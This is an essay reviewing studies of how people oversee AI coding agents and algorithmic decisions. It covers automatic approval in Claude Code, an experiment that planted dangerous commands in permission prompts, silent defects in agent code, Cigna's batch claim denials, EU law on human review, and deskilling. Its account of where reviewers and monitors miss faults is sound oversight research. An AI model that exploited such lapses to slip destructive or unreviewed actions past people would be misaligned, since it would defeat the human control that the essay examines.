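As Claude Code users gain experience, they turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from late 2025 and early 2026, when the tool asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

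Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the developer who no longer reads each command is still overseeing the agent. The company argues that her oversight depends on whether she is in a position to intervene.

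The rise in automatic approval fits the first premise, and Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust. The company also notes that some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. The comparison is also affected by who keeps using the agent. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

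It is harder to tell whether the interruptions catch faults. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about three of every hundred turns.

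Many of those corrections probably have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65 per cent said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while only 34 per cent said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who interrupts often may be very good at getting the program she wants and still overlook a command that exposes her passwords.

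Users can interrupt an agent more often and still oversee it less well. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 8 per cent of turns on a new user's tasks, and she interrupts in 5 per cent. On an experienced user's harder tasks, it makes mistakes in 20 per cent of turns, and he interrupts in 9 per cent. If every interruption stops a mistake, he interrupts almost twice as often as she does but stops a smaller share of the mistakes, 45 per cent compared with 62.5 per cent.

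Anthropic's own staff intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company presents this as progress, but it presents the rise in interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the number of interventions doesn't measure how well people oversee the agent.

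Watching an agent also catches mistakes later than approving each action does. A developer who sees the agent delete the wrong folder can stop the next command but has to restore the folder from a backup. That is acceptable for most work. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions customers' own programs took through its models were irreversible. An interruption comes too late for those actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

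Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more autonomy make up for it in other ways, as would be expected if they had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. These developers approved actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. The data are self-reported, however, and 57 per cent of respondents did say they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

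In the same survey, 105 developers said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, but 61 per cent of them also said they often approve at least one kind of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who check code carefully evidently don't take the agent's competence for granted, so their quick approvals are unlikely to come from a general trust that lowers scrutiny across the board. They may think of the code as the product and of the commands as mere steps towards it, although a command can delete data or leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

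### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

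Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check would have allowed. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

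Testers missed most dangerous commands from the start of a session. They caught 17 per cent early on and 5 per cent after 50 prompts. That fall may reflect an erosion of oversight, but changes during the session can explain at most 12 of the 95 misses per hundred dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Testers may have brought habits from other tools, or from years of clicking "OK" in dialogue boxes, but early in the session they had had hardly any time to develop trust in this particular agent on this task.

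The testers may have missed destructive commands early on because they weren't working on their own projects, so the commands threatened nothing they cared about and they had little reason to read closely. They may also have assumed that nobody would let them do real damage in a study, as some participants may have assumed in the evacuation experiment with the robot.

Some testers may have read the prompt without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, and reading the prompt won't reveal any harmful code inside the script. This may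 explain fewer of the misses in Anthropic's test, since Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous.

A second group of testers, told in advance to look for dangerous commands, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If the second group had also missed most of the commands, it would have meant that the testers lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. If the second group had caught nearly all of them, it would have meant that the first group could have recognised the danger but wasn't looking for it.

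The decline within a session is also hard to interpret. Fifty prompts in one sitting are tiring, and a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline comes from differences between testers. The experiment provides little evidence about the months over which the developer's trust grows, because it observed each tester on only one day.

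Anthropic was also justifying its switch to auto mode as the default. The company chose the commands, the test environment and the comparison, so a replication by someone without a commercial interest would be useful. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He did ask for more independent confirmation, but of the company's claims about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

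Anthropic's article also reports that in ordinary use, users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts in August 2026, up from the 93 per cent it reported in March. If the two figures are comparable, rejections fell from 7 to 3 per cent in five months. The cause could be better agents, less careful users, or some users switching to other permission settings. A high approval rate cannot establish that people approve reflexively, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that many do. Anthropic's better argument is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse it.

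People also remove the prompts on purpose. By June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Someone who writes such a rule decides once not to see prompts of that kind again. The decision may come from trust or irritation, but either way the rule continues to remove scrutiny long after the person has forgotten about it.

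### Defects that passed the tests

In the experiments so far, reviewers had to notice something wrong with a command or a recommendation. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had more ways to check the AI's work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code also had to pass an automatic test for each task, and the researchers explained that this test covered only basic functions.

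The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had an obvious defect that made the test fail in another two, and had a silent defect that the test missed in the last two. For example, one task was to add up the charges for each member of a gym-like business, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

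Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 per cent. Nine of 12 people resolved the defect with the refunds, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged two classes when one began at the moment the other ended. Because some defects were so much harder than others, the overall rate would have been quite different with another set.

Few of the failures were cases of rubber-stamping. The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived:

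| What the programmer did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these 43 cases, the programmer had made some effort beyond the minimum. More effort of the same kind would often have been useless, since rerunning the supplied example reveals nothing about refunds. These programmers mostly missed faults because they examined the wrong thing or couldn't interpret what they found. This differs from the third premise, which is that people miss faults because they examine less.

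Participants who failed to fix the defect usually didn't realise it. Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent) they gave it four or five out of five. Confidence was almost as high when the defect survived as when they had fixed it, so an employer who asks reviewers whether they are sure will learn little about which reviews failed. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though part of the additional time must have gone into repairing the code after they had found the problem.

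Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with AI agents and their detection of defects. The result supports neither the idea that long use erodes scrutiny nor the idea that regular users learn where agents go wrong. Skill in Python did help. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of experience in either direction, and the agent was new to all of them.

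Participants resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their code really performed. In the second round, more of their checks produced evidence of the defect and they interpreted that evidence better, though they didn't check more often. One participant who had failed a task began to suspect a trap and tested more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may also have contributed to the improvement. The developer with her trusted agent is in a worse position to learn, because nobody tells her after every three tasks which faults she has missed.

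The order of the tasks provides a small test of how long suspicion lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between. An agent that succeeds once after a failure may therefore regain nearly all the trust it had lost.

This result is striking but uncertain, because only six people had the correct task in between. The researchers themselves call it suggestive. The two figures add up to 13 successes, but the reported total for defects that followed a visible failure, 40 per cent of 35, is 14. One more success in the smaller group would double its rate to 18 per cent. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40 per cent) than before one (39 per cent), although by the second round all of them had seen the agent fail.

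Some of the 12 other people interviewed before the experiment described the second premise in their own words. One had examined an AI system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they check less when they are in a hurry or the task matters little. A participant in the main experiment said the same about the study's tasks, so participants may have missed some defects because they reasonably judged that little was at stake.

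### Trust, fatigue or habit

Developers who check agents less over time give several reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6 per cent had become less careful with the requests over time, and 31.8 per cent said they step back once an agent has performed reliably. One interviewee who kept seeing similar requests "stopped caring" about them. Another, who read each request before answering, found it exhausting. A third interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some code and read none of it.

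Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. However, 76.6 per cent of their respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, people haven't become habituated to every kind of prompt. But 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is hard to reconcile with the survey answers unless people are much more careful with their own files or overestimate how careful they are.

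None of these studies measured both trust in the agent and scrutiny in the same people over time, so the evidence that trust reduces scrutiny is indirect. It comes from the rise in automatic approval among experienced users, from interviews, and from reviewers who approved more of the agents' code while approving less of their colleagues'. The brief recovery in scrutiny after a visible failure would also support this explanation, if it holds up in a larger sample, because fatigue would not obviously explain why scrutiny rises when an agent makes a mistake and falls again when it gets the next task right.

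Wu and colleagues found evidence that misplaced trust is not the main reason for careless approval. If it were, people who know what can go wrong should be more careful. But of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users are likely both to hear of incidents and to click through prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Most respondents were also very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, so they seem to approve actions without close review despite their doubts.

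Fatigue is the simplest explanation for a decline over 50 prompts in one session. Because people sleep between sessions, it is a poor explanation for a change over months unless the work itself grows. Wu and colleagues' survey offers some evidence that it does. Although 83 per cent of developers said agents had reduced their workload, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint was having to read code that someone else wrote.

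The evidence for habituation in the strict sense is thinner than the title of Yu and colleagues' paper suggests. To establish it, a researcher would have to show that attention returns when the prompt changes its appearance, and none of the four main studies tried that. An experiment could separate the three causes by planting dangerous commands after a change that should affect one cause more than the others:

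| Change before the dangerous command | If trust is the cause | If fatigue is the cause | If habit is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night's rest | Scrutiny stays low | Scrutiny recovers | Scrutiny recovers partly |
| Same agent, but prompts that look different | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |
| Same kind of prompt, but an unfamiliar agent | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| News that the agent has made a serious mistake elsewhere | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |

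The effects would rarely be this clean, since a tired developer may trust the agent partly because she has no energy to doubt it.

None of the three causes accounts for the testers who would have approved a dangerous command on their first day, or for the programmers who tested the wrong requirement with great confidence. A developer who doesn't know that back-to-back classes often cause errors will overlook such an error even if she is rested, attentive and suspicious of the agent.

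## Rubber-stamping in institutions and the law on human review

Developers who answer their own agents' permission prompts can usually decide how long to read, but insurance doctors and caseworkers often can't. Their employers set the number of cases, choose what reviewers see and decide what happens when they disagree with the software. If reviews fail because of workload and incentives, these arrangements can produce rubber-stamping whatever the reviewer thinks of the software.

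### Approving without trusting

Suppose a caseworker has to clear 240 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, one every two minutes, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Even if she approves the rest instantly, she can check only 48, or one in five. Unless she can tell in advance which decisions are likely to be faulty, she will find at most about a fifth of the faults, however much or little she trusts the software.

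Disagreeing with the software may also be harder for her than agreeing. Suppose she can approve a decision with one click but has to spend 20 minutes writing a justification to reject one. Each rejection then puts her ten cases behind. She also bears sole responsibility if she rejects a correct decision, but if she approves a wrong one, she can point out that the software recommended it. She may believe that one decision in ten is wrong and still approve nearly all of them, as a colleague who trusts the software completely would.

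Tony Bader, a technology executive, makes a similar argument in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), though without data. He writes that human oversight "becomes ceremonial" if managers must defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to safe AI use. Automation bias came first with 34 per cent, followed by misaligned incentives with 27 per cent. But incentives can also cause deference. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer expects that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI "and say it looks good".

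If trust is the main cause of rubber-stamping, reviewers who doubt the software should examine its output more closely than those who believe in it, and giving everyone more time should change little. If the main cause is pressure, both groups should approve at similar rates and examine more once they have time and can disagree without penalty. An investigator needs to know what the reviewers thought of the system, how long they had, and what penalty they would have faced for overriding it.

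### Claims refused in 1.2 seconds

One of the best-documented cases of rubber-stamping is at Cigna, a large American health insurer. For more than a decade, it has used a system called PxDx to check each claim against a simple list of the tests and treatments it accepts for the patient's diagnosis. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

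One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Reading each file for one minute would have taken about 2,000 hours, about six times what a full-time employee works in two months. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

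Most of the evidence suggests that Cigna's doctors signed off on the PxDx list because of pressure rather than trust. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, and one found it "very frustrating". The process left doctors no time to read, and they received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica reported no formal penalty for overruling the list, but a doctor would have needed patient records that the process did not provide to do so. The scorecards counted refusals, so they don't show how often doctors overruled the list. The former employees may also have been more critical than those who stayed.

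Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, did trust it. He said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse, and that having doctors review each one would be inefficient. His trust in the list shaped the doctors' work even if they did not trust it themselves.

Cigna also had little to lose from a wrong refusal. It estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. If patients with a valid claim appeal at that rate and always win, wrongly refusing a $350 blood test costs the insurer $17.50 on average in repayments, and patients pay the rest. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed over a $350 test. Cigna upheld its refusal, and he won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test.

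Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide because they used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording plainly requires the director to make the decision, and that pushing a button after an algorithm has made it is not enough. California law also allows only qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and he wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even provide oversight.

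The judge had to take the patients' factual allegations as true at that stage, and he dismissed some of their other claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable that runs into May 2027, so the court is unlikely to determine how the doctors really worked any time soon.

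### When reviewers' workload doubles

Cigna's process was fast by design. Review can also become less thorough because the workload grows. This happened at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

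| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes grew so much, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. This fits the workload explanation, that each reviewer spreads a fixed amount of careful attention over more work. Growing trust could produce the same result only if it happened to offset the doubled load almost exactly.

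If the simplest version of the workload argument were right, more faults should then get through. He and colleagues found no sign of this in the company's reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), which made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project.

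The fall in the share of changes reverted is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the missing human reviews did not matter. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and they often repair it with a further change instead. The AI tools reviewed most changes by the end, so they may also have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The number of reverts per developer did rise by about 40 per cent, but more slowly than output.

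*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people who review code, and 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes.

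That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. If reviewers had come to trust AI-written code in general, the gap should also have appeared among ordinary contributors. The review rate for people who ran many agents at once fell below 30 per cent, but the same people's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

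### Officials who follow the machine, and officials who don't

Pressure is a less convincing explanation for some police decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes research on London officers who used live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Nobody had ordered the officers to follow the system, but they judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were, so at least two-thirds of the matches they judged correct were wrong.

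The officers seem to have trusted the matches too much, but haste might also explain their overestimate. An officer watching a live camera may have to decide before the person disappears into a crowd, and may think stopping an innocent person is less serious than losing a suspect. Researchers could test the effect of haste by showing the same matches to officers with no time limit. If those officers still believed three times too many, haste could not be the explanation.

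American judges often override algorithms instead of rubber-stamping them. Lumbroso discusses Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, where a risk score helps to identify nonviolent offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. The judge sees a ticked box on the cover sheet if an offender qualifies. The state widened its sentencing guidelines so that the judge complies with them whether or not she follows this recommendation. She has to give written reasons only if she departs from the guidelines altogether.

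Virginia's judges could therefore disagree with almost no penalty, and they used that freedom in different ways. They gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same score. Green reports that judges elsewhere in the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release people before trial, which raised detention rates. These cases show that officials do not always defer to software when they have authority and face no penalty for disagreeing, but overriding a system does not prove that they reviewed the case well.

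Incentives may explain the direction of those overrides. A judge may face public anger if someone she releases commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone hears about a harmless person who spent a month in jail. She could therefore reject many accurate recommendations to release defendants even if she thinks the algorithm is usually right. To find out whether distrust of the algorithm or fear of blame is responsible, a researcher would have to ask judges how risky they think each defendant is and compare their answers with their decisions.

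### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

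Institutions can easily satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Giving officials discretion to override an algorithm helps little if they tend to reject its good recommendations and follow its bad ones. Policies on meaningful review also expect officials to understand the algorithm's output, but studies have found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. The competition screeners who read GPT-4's rationales had a similar problem.

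Green next argues that an ineffective safeguard does harm because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the score itself needs to be accurate and fair.

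Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. He argues that governments adopt algorithms because these predict better than officials, who then have to check a system that outperforms them. But a less accurate person can still find errors, as the tax adviser's client did by working out her own answers. Green himself cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

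Green could answer that catching some errors is not enough for decisions about prison or child custody. This argument is stronger, and it supports his proposal that agencies publish evidence that their form of human oversight works and obtain public approval before using an algorithm for such decisions. His claim that oversight rules give flawed systems legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without those rules.

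### Who takes the blame

After Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible because they chose to use it.

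*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person who absorbs the blame similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the backup pumps. Managers had not repaired a recurring fault in the filters. The presidential commission described these wider problems but also concluded that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. She objects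 to explanations that focus on the operators and neglect the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Blame does not always encourage approval, because a reviewer who expects punishment for every fault she misses has a strong reason to look harder. That may improve her work if she has the time and knowledge she needs. The caseworker with two minutes per decision has the same reason to look harder but doesn't have the time. Her employer also has less reason to reduce her caseload if he can blame her when something goes wrong.

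### When the law counts a decision as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene. Green points out that the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer to escape the rule.

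Regulators have tried to prevent rubber-stamping. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office advises that a decision still counts as automated if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it.

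In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed another gap in the law. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have little protection, because the rule on automated decisions would apply only to the lender, which usually can't explain the score, and not to the agency, which can.

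A human signature at the bank is therefore not enough to put the agency's score outside Article 22. But the court did not specify how much influence is too much, or how carefully a loan officer has to examine an application. A score can also influence a loan officer who scrutinizes it. The officer might check every score against the applicant's bank statements and still agree with 95 per cent of them because they are accurate. Some official guidance treats such frequent agreement as a sign that the process is really automated. Green objects that an algorithm that needs many overrides should be repaired or abandoned, and a reviewer could meet a quota of overrides by rejecting cases at random.

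The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer's abilities. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias.

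Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time per case, so an organisation could comply even if a caseworker has 240 decisions a day and no time to review them properly, unless a court interprets "support" to include a manageable workload.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

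### What a reviewer would have to show

Taken together, the GDPR guidance, the Cigna order and Article 14 suggest what evidence a reviewer would need if someone challenged her decision:

- She had the authority to decide otherwise, and her employer did not punish people for using it.
- She had the relevant file, understood it and opened it.
- Her caseload left her enough time to read it.
- Her decision depended on what she found there.

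None of the four conditions concerns how much a reviewer trusts the system. A doctor who thinks highly of it can meet them all, but even a sceptical doctor cannot do so in 1.2 seconds per claim. If the patients' allegations are true, Cigna's doctors did not open the files and had no time to. Virginia's judges plainly had authority, but the state did not require them to record why they accepted or ignored a recommendation, so nobody could check the basis for their decisions.

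That last condition is the hardest to prove. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning that the reviewer would have approved whatever the case contained. He proposes that every important decision include a statement of what would have changed it. Suppose a loan officer rejects an application and writes only "low score", which would fit every rejection. Now suppose she writes instead that the score reflects two missed payments, that the bank statements confirm them, and that she would have approved the loan if they had been the bank's own error. A supervisor can then check the statements, and can give her a similar application in which the bank was at fault to see whether she approves it.

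Lumbroso acknowledges that people can invent such reasons after deciding, but courts already require something similar of judges. In New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts and the legal conclusions. The state's Supreme Court has ruled that "naked conclusions" are not enough, and it reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how he arrived at a sum of money.

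## Lost skill and AI training on unexamined approvals

An employer can give a reviewer more time and authority within a week, but she also needs to understand what she reviews, and she may lose that knowledge if the AI does all the work. Companies may also train later models on her unexamined approvals. Both possibilities bear on the erosion argument's fourth premise, that missed faults do more harm than the saved attention is worth. If a lapse today makes faults harder to catch next year, its harm includes the faults missed then as well as the immediate damage.

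Lijo's model of checking gives an idea of how much more. It treats the average time a reviewer needs to find a fault as fixed. In the earlier example, that time was five minutes, one draft in ten was faulty, and the total burden came to 18.3 minutes per draft. If the reviewer loses so much skill that she needs ten minutes, twice as many drafts go out faulty (1.7 per cent instead of 0.85) even if she adjusts her checking perfectly, and the burden rises to about 29 minutes per draft. She or her employer would bear the difference on every later draft, so a lasting loss of skill could easily outweigh the time she saved by reading less. A loss that disappeared after a few days of practice would matter far less.

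### Bainbridge on the operator's lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

A person who only monitors an automated process gets little practice at controlling it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that such skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner when she takes over. Her knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.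 Yet the operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

The loss of skill may stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, skills that later operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not replace that training, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

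None of this requires trusting the AI. A developer who doubts every line her coding agent writes still gets less practice at writing code than she did before. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the argument to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article offers no data on such lawyers, however, and reviewing contracts is also practice. A lawyer who reads each draft closely may keep the skills she needs for review even if she becomes slower at drafting, but a lawyer who approves drafts without reading them gets no practice at either.

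### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

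The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. This is a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

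This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection.

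The patients differed as well. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

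With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That is also below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain why both rates were lower, as would a loss of skill that outweighed the AI's help.

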